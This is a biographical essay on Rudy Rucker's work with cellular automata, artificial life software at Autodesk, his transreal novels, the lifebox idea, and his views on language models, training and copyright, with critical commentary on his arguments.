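In August 1987 the department received a CAM-6, a circuit board that Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus had designed at MIT to run cellular automata. It cost about $1,500 and arrived in a plastic bag with no cables, software or instructions. A technician made a cable, Toffoli sent the software, and Rucker learned Forth, the unusual programming language the board required. With the board installed, an ordinary PC could produce something like a light show. Rucker took it to parties and, that autumn, to the first workshop on artificial life, held at Los Alamos for researchers trying to make programs that behave like living things.

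### John Walker and CA Lab

In October he took the board to the Hackers Conference, an annual gathering of programmers who used "hacker" as a compliment. Programmers there took it out of his computer and told him it had only simple circuits and a lot of fast memory, with no special processor. One of them, John Walker, thought ordinary software could do the same job. Walker was a founder of Autodesk, a company north of San Francisco that had grown rich from selling AutoCAD, a drafting program for architects and engineers.

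Such software can run faster by looking up answers instead of computing them. John Wharton, a chip designer taking Rucker's course on cellular automata, showed him how to update four cells at a time from a stored table. In rule 30, for example, the next states of four neighbouring cells depend only on those four and one more on each side. These six cells have only 64 possible combinations of 0s and 1s, so a program can store all the answers in advance.

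Walker mailed Rucker a working simulator in July 1988, according to an account Rucker wrote in April 1989. In his memoir, Rucker says Walker wrote it during Autodesk's week-long Christmas break. The earlier account is better evidence of when Walker wrote the first version, though he may have rewritten the program that Christmas. Even with every trick the two men knew, the finished software ran at only about one update a second on an IBM PC/AT. The hardware Rucker had seen in Boston in 1985 ran at sixty, but the software needed no special board.

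By then Rucker wanted to work for Autodesk. The owner of his rented house had sold it for $450,000, and looking for another on a professor's salary made him feel poor. After a man he had sat next to in Giles's lectures murdered seven people at a company laboratory in February 1988, Rucker began to wonder whether the university was paying him enough. Autodesk hired him as a consultant in August and then as an employee. San Jose State gave him half-time leave, later full-time, because industry was the best place for a computer science professor to keep up to date.

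Autodesk released *Rudy Rucker's Cellular Automata Laboratory*, or CA Lab, in June 1989 at $59.95. Users could run the sample rules or write their own in a standard programming language. Rucker supplied rules and a 265-page manual, and Walker, who had written the simulator, let Rucker's name go on the box. They later had to rename it CelLab because Computer Associates objected to the initials.

IBM executives asked Rucker what cellular automata were good for after he gave a talk at their laboratory in 1987, and customers at trade fairs kept asking the same thing. He could say that automata might one day simulate turbulence or the flow of heat, but he valued them mainly as beautiful art that had changed how he saw the world. His usual reply at the fairs, that you stare at them for hundreds of hours and "they eat your brain", was honest but gave a company little reason to keep paying for them.

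### Chaos, virtual reality and the end of the job

CA Lab was the first title in a planned series of programs about science. The second, *James Gleick's CHAOS: The Software*, let users experiment with mathematics from Gleick's bestselling book *Chaos*. Chaos here means behaviour that looks messy but follows an exact rule. One example in the program was the Mandelbrot set. To test whether a point on the plane belongs to the set, one treats the point as a complex number, c, starts from zero, and repeatedly squares the current number and adds c. The point is in the set if the results never grow without limit. This short procedure produces a shape whose edge shows new detail however far one zooms in.

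Rucker wrote this program with Josh Gordon, an Autodesk programmer who often told him that he was out of his depth, and Rucker agreed. Fourmilab gives the release date as November 1989, but according to Rucker's memoir, they worked on it through 1990 and shipped it in 1991. It sold better than CA Lab, but its profits hardly mattered to Autodesk because AutoCAD earned so much more.

Autodesk also had a virtual reality laboratory, with goggles that held a small screen for each eye and gloves that tracked the fingers. Rucker wrote a demonstration in which a flock of three- and four-dimensional shapes circles the user. The company called its planned system Autodesk Cyberspace and tried to trademark the name. This annoyed William Gibson, who had coined the word "cyberspace".

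The system looked likely to fail, and Autodesk's share price fell. A new chief executive, Carol Bartz, closed the research division in 1992. The company offered Rucker work in Michigan on the mathematics of curves, but he didn't want to leave California. He took a severance payment and the rights to his unfinished third program, then returned to full-time teaching in the autumn of 1993.

### The ants that evolved badly

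The Waite Group Press published that third program, BOPPERS, in 1993 on a disk with the book *Artificial Life Lab*. Rucker named it after the robots in his novels. He could use it to try out, on a small scale, the evolution of programs he had proposed in *Infinity and the Mind*.

The creatures he cared about most were virtual ants that crawled around the screen. Each ant had a genome, a string of 0s and 1s that determined how it looked and behaved. The manual describes several ways to produce new genomes. In crossover, the program cuts two parent genomes at the same place and swaps the pieces. If it cuts 11110000 and 10101010 after the third digit, the children are 11101010 and 10110000. Mutation flips a single digit. "Zapping" replaces a creature's whole genome with random digits, which would kill an animal but can be useful in a simulation. The computer can hold only a limited number of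 genomes, so only selected ones survive to breed.

Rucker calls this genetic programming, a phrase that normally means breeding programs whose structure can change. He bred strings of settings, which is usually called a genetic algorithm, and he gives that name to a chapter of the manual.

The ants were supposed to get better at eating one another, but Rucker admits in *New AI * Writer Bots * What is Reality?*, an interview from June 2026, that they "didn't evolve all that well". Evolution moved each ant's several behaviour settings up and down but couldn't add any that he had left out, and he was never sure that he had provided enough. He calls deciding what kind of system to evolve in the first place a deep problem in AI. He also came to think that evolution is too slow to copy in software, because nature runs it across a whole planet at once.

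His explanation is plausible, but the manual suggests another. It warns that in a small population with short genomes, all the creatures can easily become identical, and crossing two identical parents produces nothing new. This could have limited the ants' evolution however many settings they had. Either way, the experience counts against his 1982 prediction that a few years of running time might be enough to show significant results.

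### *The Hacker and the Ants*

Rucker began *The Hacker and the Ants*, a transreal novel about his life from 1986 to 1992, while he was still at Autodesk. He continued working on it in the autumn after he lost the job, and published it in 1994.

The hero of *The Hacker and the Ants*, Jerzy Rugby, is a hapless programmer who develops robots and tests them in virtual reality. His boss and an evil estate agent draw him into a plot. Virtual ants get into the powerful chips in people's televisions and turn every programme into computer graphics, and the authorities charge Jerzy with treason, as they did Cobb Anderson in *Software*. When his robot, Studly, is slow to help him, Jerzy guesses that it has gone over to the ants, and Studly replies, "The ants mean you no harm."

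Most of this clearly comes from Rucker's own life. He had worked on ants and on virtual reality, and his family had spent two years in a rented house while estate agents showed buyers around it. Rucker says he loosely based the boss on Walker, who enjoyed the book but objected to the character's death in the last chapter. Walker wrote an extra chapter and put it on his own website. In it, the boss has faked his death and explains to an awestruck Jerzy what was really going on.

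The novel's ants take over television, though the ants in Rucker's own experiment barely learned to eat one another. Its portrayal of people seems to have been more accurate, since Rucker reports that many programmers found the book unusually realistic about Silicon Valley.

### Research on cellular automata

Rucker published his first research paper on cellular automata, *Symbiotic Programming*, in the journal *Complex Systems* in 1989. He combined two programs by keeping both whole inside a longer one and giving them an arena in which to interact, instead of splicing half of one to half of the other. He used this method on the CAM-6 to find what he calls "new and lively" rules. Neither program loses a part it needs, but the programs grow quickly, and after ten rounds of combining programs of equal length, the result would be 1,024 times as long as the originals. Someone also has to watch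 the screen to judge whether a rule is lively.

His next project gave the cells a continuous range of values instead of a few fixed states. From 1993 to 1997 the Electric Power Research Institute in Palo Alto paid for part of his time, and he and his students wrote a program called CAPOW (Cellular Automata for Power simulation). *Interim CAPOW Project Report* (Rucker, 1994) compares a one-dimensional automaton to a wire of computing points, a two-dimensional one to a scarf, and a three-dimensional one to jelly.

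The main mathematical result of this work was a 1996 paper with Daniel Ostrov, a mathematician at Santa Clara University, that revisited a 1955 experiment in which Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Ulam simulated a row of particles joined by springs. With ordinary springs and suitable units, a particle at height u, whose left and right neighbours are at heights l and r, has acceleration (l − u) + (r − u), so its neighbours pull it towards their heights. Fermi, Pasta and Ulam added to this a small multiple of (r − u)² − (u − l)², or the same expression with cubes. Each particle still responds only to its neighbours, so the row is a cellular automaton whose cells hold continuous values.

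In *Continuous-valued Cellular Automata for Nonlinear Wave Equations*, Ostrov and Rucker derived the equations for these waves when the row is treated as a smooth string. They also studied when a simulation stays stable. In one step, a cell can be affected only by its neighbours, so the simulation can't reproduce a wave that should travel more than one cell per step, and the numbers may grow without limit. Finally, they ran the waves in CAPOW and confirmed that a wave that starts as a simple curve becomes complicated but later returns almost to its original shape, a result that had surprised the 1955 team.

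Several people had already introduced continuous cellular automata independently, with versions dating from the mid-1970s, according to Wolfram Science's *History [of continuous cellular automata]*. Rucker and Ostrov contributed careful work on one family of equations. *Continuous-Valued Cellular Automata in Two Dimensions* (Rucker, 2003) extended the approach to two-dimensional grids and to rules that model reacting chemicals. Rucker cheerfully admits that CAPOW never proved very useful to power engineers, but it produced rotating spirals with smaller spirals on their edges. He later named his memoir, *Nested Scrolls*, after them.

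### *Mondo 2000*, computer games and retirement

Rucker was also involved in Berkeley's counterculture and wrote for *Mondo 2000*, a magazine that covered computers and psychedelic drugs. Its editors were two people who called themselves Queen Mu and R. U. Sirius. Queen Mu paid him for a talk on cyberpunk with a peppermint tin full of marijuana. She lost his articles, demanded rewrites, lost those too and never paid for the ones she printed.

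When *Mondo*'s editors won a contract for a book of extracts in 1991 and couldn't see how to organise it, Sirius told Rucker they needed a mathematical logician. Rucker insisted on being paid his share in advance, then arranged the material alphabetically, like an encyclopedia. In the entry on "wetware" he cited Max Yukawa, a character from his own novel, as his authority, and nobody noticed. The book helped put cyberpunk on the cover of *Time* in February 1993, but *Mondo* didn't benefit for long. It came out at most twice a year, and *Wired*, a better-organised newcomer, took over its subject.

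All this left Rucker little time for fiction. *The Hollow Earth*, a historical novel in which a Virginian farm boy travels inside the Earth with Edgar Allan Poe, took about three years because he could only write steadily in the holidays. After he returned from Autodesk, the university gave him harder courses and more committees, and as he approached fifty he still didn't have tenure.

He put much of his effort into teaching students to write computer games, which he valued because they draw on nearly every part of computer science. Drawing and moving graphics in Windows takes a lot of difficult code, so he wrote that code for his students, who could then build a complete game, such as a version of *Asteroids* or *Pac-Man*, in a single term. He called it the Pop framework, after his father, and revised the code and his notes every term. While adding three-dimensional graphics in June 2001,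 he worked so hard and drank so much coffee that he had palpitations and considered going to hospital. He went scuba diving instead, and his heart was fine an hour after he left the computer. He published the code and notes as a textbook, *Software Engineering and Computer Games*, in December 2002.

The languages and systems kept changing, and on his website Rucker compares computer science to a Stairmaster, an exercise machine you climb without getting anywhere. He retired in the summer of 2004 to spend more time writing, and said he was fully ready to give up programming.

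## Writing, memoir and blog since 2004

In 2005 Rucker published *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul*, a long nonfiction book on what he had learned about minds from two decades of computing. He is a descendant of the philosopher Hegel, and the title is a Hegelian triad, in which a thesis and its opposite lead to a third idea that reconciles them. As he explained in Voices in AI's *Episode 76*, a 2018 podcast interview, the thesis is the lifebox, a program that imitates a person. The antithesis is the soul, the inner experience that technology seems unable to capture. The synthesis is the shell of the cone snail, a sea snail. The shell's pattern of small triangles looks random, but the animal produces it by a biological computation. Rucker concludes that a computation can be as rich as anything else in nature, so a mind could be a computation.

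The shell is a good counterexample for people who think computation is clunky, but it explains little about the soul, because a pattern can be complicated without feeling anything. When the podcast's host, Byron Reese, objected that a dropped phone feels no pain, Rucker replied that people have a more complicated system running in them, but that even a rock is conscious. He was relying on a belief from *Infinity and the Mind* that he had partly withdrawn in 2005.

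### How a lifebox would work

In *Shirley Interview* (May 2023), a conversation with the cyberpunk novelist John Shirley, Rucker describes a lifebox as having two parts. The back end is a large, indexed collection of what a person has written and said. The front end is a chatbot that searches this collection, combines what it finds into a smoothly worded answer, and keeps a record of its conversations with each visitor. Rucker expected bereaved families to be eager to buy lifeboxes.

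His own version, Rudy's Lifebox, has only the back end. It searches his website, where Rucker has collected his answers to 540 interview questions, about 150,000 words in all. John Walker, his old boss at Autodesk, got further. In *The Roaring Twenties*, a joint blog post from December 2023, Walker says he made two custom versions of ChatGPT from his own books in less than an hour, by attaching each book and writing a paragraph of instructions on how to answer. A custom chatbot of this kind looks things up in the attached text, which is very close to Rucker's design. It doesn't change the model's internal settings, although Walker thought it did.

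Rucker considers a lifebox a weak form of immortality. In *Free Will, Immortality, and Sylvia*, written six weeks after Sylvia died in January 2023, he says that she lives on in his memory "in this weak sense", which he equates with living on in a lifebox. This may comfort the survivors, but it gives the dead person no new experiences.

He has changed his mind about how soon fully convincing lifeboxes will arrive. The 2005 book suggests 2100, and in 2018 he thought general machine intelligence was about a hundred years away. After ChatGPT appeared, he said lifeboxes might take only ten years if people think the way such programs do.

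### Incompleteness in nature

In an appendix to the book, Rucker tried to extend Gödel's incompleteness theorem from arithmetic to the physical world. He claimed that for most complex natural processes, any correct scientific theory leaves some statement about the process undecided. He took from Wolfram the premises that natural processes are computations and that the complex ones are universal, meaning they could in principle run any program.

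The rest follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can tell which computations stop. Suppose a correct theory could settle, for a universal computer and every possible input, whether the computer will eventually stop. A machine could then find the answer for any input by listing the theory's proofs until it reached one that settled the matter. This would be a general method of the kind Turing proved impossible, so a correct theory must leave at least one case undecided.

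Rucker admits that this is a plausibility argument, not a rigorous proof. The second premise is the weak point, since nobody has shown that a growing tree or a turbulent stream is universal. A universal computer also needs unlimited memory and time, which a tree doesn't have, so an observer could settle a question about what the tree does in its lifetime by watching it.

He uses the same ideas to explain free will, which he calls an illusion. If an oak could start again with the same sun, wind and rain, it would grow into the same tree, and a person who relived a life would make the same blunders. Life still feels fresh because nobody can work out the result without living through it. His interviewer, Giulio Prisco, found this unsatisfying, with some reason. Rule 30 is also unpredictable, and nobody thinks it makes choices. Rucker's argument explains why determinism needn't be boring, but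 most people want more than that from free will.

### *Postsingular* and *Hylozoic*

Rucker used to mock the idea of a technological singularity, popularised by the novelist Vernor Vinge, in which AI programs design ever smarter programs until progress explodes. According to io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, he changed his mind after reading Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which showed him that writers could set stories after a singularity. In *Postsingular Writing Notes*, Rucker (2007) records that he finished a review of *Accelerando* on 5 September 2005 and a week later began the story that opens his own novel, *Postsingular*. The notes run to 143,000 words, longer than the 89,500-word novel.

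In *Postsingular* (2007), a mad scientist plans to grind the Earth into nanomachines that will run a virtual copy of it. Ond Lutter and his autistic son, Chu, find a way to stop the nanomachines. Ond then releases friendlier machines called orphids, which cover everything on Earth and connect it to a network. When he disconnects, he can't remember what he was just thinking, because the network had been doing some of his thinking.

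After readers questioned the book's science, Rucker (2008), in *Fundamental Limits to Virtual Reality, Part 1*, defended his view that a virtual Earth could never replace the real one. He argued that nature's computations have no shortcuts, so simulating a group of particles takes about as many particles and as much time as the real event. A simulation smaller than the Earth would therefore have to simplify. One that used all the Earth's matter might have enough computing power, but grinding up the planet would destroy the patterns it needed to copy. Even if the machines copied every blade of grass before grinding it up, they would only be reproducing behavior that, in Rucker's view, the grass already computed by itself.

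Rucker answered his critics in *Fundamental Limits to Virtual Reality, Part 2*. One of them, Vidar Hokstad, argued that a simulation only has to fool the people inside it, and could make up the atoms when somebody looked through a microscope. Rucker replied that the details of nature might not be random. This doesn't answer the objection, because the inhabitants still wouldn't know the difference. He has a good case that a perfect copy would be pointless, but a convincing one might not be.

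Another reader pointed out that artificial grass would at least be programmable. Rucker agreed that this was important, and in the sequel, *Hylozoic* (2009), characters merge telepathically with atoms and reprogram them. Rocks talk in the novel, and its title comes from hylozoism, the doctrine that all matter is alive.

A third reader reminded him that Cobb Anderson, in *Software*, had seemed to approve of living as a program. Rucker was still "somewhat comfortable" with equating soul and software, but he now thought the software went much deeper, down to the laws of physics. He expected people who wanted immortality to grow new bodies.

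### Free fiction, a private press and a memoir

Tor published *Postsingular* in print while Rucker gave away an electronic edition. He told the interviewer Bertram Niessen that he had picked up the practice from Cory Doctorow and Stross. He also edited *Flurb*, a free science fiction webzine that ran for thirteen issues between 2006 and 2012, according to Locus.

In *POD and Ebooks*, Rucker (2008) reports that he couldn't find a small press to reissue *Spacetime Donuts* or *The Sex Sphere* in the usual way. He was considering print on demand, where each copy is printed only after someone orders it. He later started his own imprint, Transreal Books, and used it for new work too, including the 2012 novel *Turing & Burroughs*. He also kept working with other publishers, and in 2018 he said that Night Shade Books would reissue nine of his older books the following year.

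In the summer of 2008 a blood vessel burst in Rucker's brain, and he spent several days in a coma. He recalls that waking up was like a jump cut in a film, and he expects death to be the same cut with no scene after it. The scare persuaded him to write his memoir, *Nested Scrolls*, while he still could. He wanted it to read like a novel, with scenes, characters and conversation rather than a list of dates, and he knew how to do that after decades of turning his life into fiction. Some of the memoir's dates are unreliable.

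PS Publishing brought the memoir out in Britain in July 2011, and Tor in the United States that December. Rucker's web page for the book quotes favourable reviews, some of which describe its style. Paul Witcover, in Locus, called it "pleasantly meandering" and "chattily digressive", and Rick Kleffel noted that the flat, declarative sentences made the events more entertaining. The memoir won the 2011 Emperor Norton Award, a San Francisco prize named after a nineteenth-century resident who proclaimed himself Emperor of the United States. In *Rudy Rucker interview* (Byrne, 2012), a conversation about the memoir, Rucker admires how calm people look in old films, where nobody has a smartphone.

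### *Juicy Ghosts*, *Sqinks* and Bruce Sterling

*Juicy Ghosts* (2021) combines the lifebox with Rucker's doubts about living as a program. In the novel, large companies store people's lifeboxes and make the stored minds do gig work to pay for their storage. A juicy ghost is a lifebox linked to living flesh, such as a clone or an animal, which supplies the hungers, fears and physical sensations that Rucker thinks a program lacks. An insane president is killed at his third inauguration. Rucker couldn't find an American publisher for the novel, so he published it himself. In June 2026 he said that he had written it before Donald Trump's first election, but a year earlier he had dated it to 2020, near the end of Trump's first term.

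A telemarketer who knew Sylvia had cancer rang several times a day asking for her. Rucker fantasised about shooting him, then changed the family's number and wrote "Tooniverse Telemarketer", in which a caller torments a woman whose husband is dying. After Sylvia died, he wrote little for a while and thought he might be turning into a painter. He had taken up painting in 1999 while working on a novel about Peter Bruegel, and by 2023 he had finished about 250 pictures.

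Late that year some odd creatures appeared in one of his paintings, and he began a novel about them. The hero of *Sqinks* (2025) is a washed-up, widowed science fiction writer who lives in a shipping container on San Francisco Bay and is writing a novel called *Sqinks*. In January 2024 Rucker said he had partly modelled the character Carol on Sylvia. By 2025 he was describing Carol as a portrait of his new partner, Barb Ash. He jokingly uses the phrase "pure logic at work" for later events in the book, when a billion rubbery sqinks fill a baseball stadium and an immense talking potato appears.

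Rucker still publishes new stories on his blog and reads them on a podcast. Its 115th episode, in July 2024, was "Big Germs", a fantasy about getting rid of all guns. In autumn 2026 he and Bruce Sterling were guests at Armadillocon, a convention in Austin, where they sat on a panel called "What Is Cyberpunk". They agreed to write an eleventh story together.

*The Bottle Imps* (Rucker and Sterling, 2026) borrows the wish-granting imp from a story by Robert Louis Stevenson. Lou, a sacked professor of marine biology, and his stepdaughter, Amparo, dive for jade and bring up two imps who offer them one wish each. Lou wastes his by saying he wishes they could have lunch first, and a Taco Bell party pack floats in through the window. Amparo asks for a truck exactly like her boyfriend's and gets his actual truck. Rucker painted a picture to go with the story, and Sterling made an animation with AI.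 The story appeared on the website Boing Boing at Halloween and in a new edition of *Transreal Cyberpunk*, the collection of their joint stories, which grew from nine stories to eleven.

### Rucker's account of the new AI

In his June 2026 interview, Rucker explains why language models succeeded by describing two earlier approaches that failed. Early researchers hoped to build a logical system that could deduce everything, which he says was doomed. He himself had expected programs to evolve, but evolution proved too slow.

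The successful approach was to train a huge network of simulated neurons to predict the next word. The network receives a phrase with its ending removed, predicts what comes next, compares its prediction with the real text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that control how strongly the neurons affect one another. Rucker admits this sounds trivial, but he thinks size changes everything, just as fifteen pool balls only bounce around but a billion begin to flow like water. The network ends up with perhaps a trillion weights, and he is sure nobody will ever understand in detail how they work.

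This is a better account than the one he gave Shirley in 2023, when he claimed to have predicted that only evolution could produce powerful AI and described ChatGPT's networks as "artificially-evolved". Evolution needs a population of competing programs, whereas training usually improves a single network by calculating which small change to each weight would have made its guess better. Rucker knew this method, called backpropagation, from teaching AI at San Jose State.

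His appeal to Gödel is much shakier. He says that Gödel, Turing and the logician Alfred Tarski showed that an intelligent system has to be an incomprehensible tangle. In Rucker (2024), *ChatGPT Writing. "Skinks in Rubber Flight"*, he goes further, claiming that Gödel proved it impossible, even in principle, to understand a network's weights. Gödel did not prove this; his theorem limits what a consistent set of axioms can prove about arithmetic. Turing's result rules out any single method for predicting every program, but people can still understand particular programs. Rucker also conflates understanding a system with predicting it. Anyone can understand rule 30 completely, for example, but the only known way to find its millionth row is to run it.

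If these theorems did stop a logical system from thinking, they would also stop a neural network, which is a program following exact rules. The nearest thing to support for Rucker is the conclusion he drew from Gödel in 1982, that people can't write out and fully understand a program with exactly their own mathematical powers. But that conclusion assumes that people can see that their own reasoning is consistent, and it doesn't apply to every large network. On the podcast in 2018, he said more simply that logical AI failed because it was too unwieldy and never worked very well.

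Rucker also leaves out part of the training. In 2026 he says that nobody tells the networks whether their answers are correct, because the task would take a trillion years. This is broadly true of the first stage, when the text itself supplies the answers. But in their 2023 post, Walker had explained to him the next stage, in which people rank a model's replies and further training makes replies like the highly ranked ones more likely. Walker compared this to giving the model a food pellet or a shock.

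Human feedback helps turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions and refuses some requests. Rucker got one such refusal when he asked ChatGPT to answer as Rudy Rucker. It replied that it was not Rudy Rucker and offered to direct him to Rucker's writings. He guessed that its designers didn't want it to impersonate people. Next-word prediction alone would hardly explain the refusal, since Rucker so often speaks as himself in his books.

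### The test on *Sqinks*

In January 2024 Rucker gave ChatGPT a passage of about 500 words from the novel, in which Oliver and Carol escape from a museum on two flying creatures that have eaten its Andy Warhol paintings. He asked it twice to continue the passage in his style. In the first version, Carol uses a device called the Artmover 3000 to return the paintings, and floating art curators from the future let everyone off with a warning. In the second, the creatures grow new Warhols on their skins and the heroes hang them like "art ninjas". Rucker had expected bland pap and was "flabbergasted". He found it crushing that the two versions were completely different and that the program could have gone on producing more all day.

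In the 2026 interview he describes what seems to be the same test, though he recalls the 500 words as the first half of a chapter. He now calls the result "damn good", but not good enough to use. The printed text better supports the second judgement. Both versions solve the characters' problem easily, and in one the narrator admires the city as "a Rudy Rucker dreamscape", a phrase that names his style instead of using it. Rucker says that when he chooses his next sentence he may also be advancing the plot, recalling something from his life, working out a thought experiment or making a joke. He expected later versions of ChatGPT to do all this. His 2026 verdict, "I'm still the king", therefore needs a newer test, and he admits he hasn't tried today's models on transreal fiction.

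Rucker blames dull machine prose on low "heat", usually called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Suppose that at temperature 1, "prayers" is four times as likely as "regrets" to follow "thoughts and". At temperature *T*, the odds are 4 to the power 1/*T* to 1, so they are 16 to 1 at 0.5 and 2 to 1 at 2. At 0, the model always picks "prayers".

Rucker had hoped that higher temperatures would make a model wittier. Walker tested this for their 2023 post by asking ChatGPT for the meaning of life at different temperatures. At 0 it gave a bland paragraph about personal beliefs, at 1.5 it wrote "seeking PHI subjectivities", and at 2 it produced gibberish. Rucker liked the gibberish best, but concluded that raising the temperature isn't enough to produce genius.

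### Learning from his books

Rucker has put almost all his books online and hopes AI companies will train models on them, a practice many other writers object to. He wants readers, and he thinks people who like a free copy may buy a more convenient one. He also wants the programs to imitate him, because that would mean "more Rudy books". He believes that ChatGPT has already been trained on his writings and that a working lifebox needs only a suitable front end. This position is easier for a retired professor to hold than for someone who makes a living from writing, and Rucker does expect writers of predictable scripts and speeches to lose their jobs.

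Rucker maintains that a model learns from books much as a young author does, and that this is "completely legal". In his view, Anthropic's only offence in the best-known lawsuit was to use pirated copies. The judge in that case, William Alsup, made much the same distinction in June 2025, ruling that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not. The same week, however, Judge Vince Chhabria warned in a case against Meta that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model could flood the market with competing books. Meta won because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of such harm. Neither ruling binds other courts, so "completely" is too strong. Models can also reproduce passages they have memorised, which is copying in the ordinary sense. Rucker's own cheerful forecast of endless new Rudy Rucker novels also resembles the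 flood of competing books that Chhabria warned about.

### The singularity and AI risk

Rucker doubts that the singularity will happen as Vinge described it. He told Shirley that smart programs might not want to design smarter ones, since "there's more to life than intelligence". But they wouldn't have to want it if their owners told them to. In any case, he expects people to go on eating, laughing and having sex much as before.

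When Shirley asked whether fear of AI was justified, Rucker replied, "Fear of what?" He said he thought online scams were nothing new. He also brought up lost jobs, but hoped machines would take over the dull parts of work and leave people to deal with one another. He had been more critical on Voices in AI, where he complained about programs that make spam calls, enforce badly understood rules and produce inaccurate predictions to justify harmful policies. He was still optimistic about the future, partly because a farmer with a hundred cows had told him that no disease ever kills all of them.

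Rucker has said very little in these interviews about AI escaping human control, although the boppers do so in *Software*. Walker raised the subject in their joint post by quoting his own earlier remark that artificial general intelligence "may be our final invention", but Rucker didn't discuss it. In 2025, speaking about threats to the future in general, he said that "people worry too much". In June 2026 he was most frightened that Trump might start a nuclear war.
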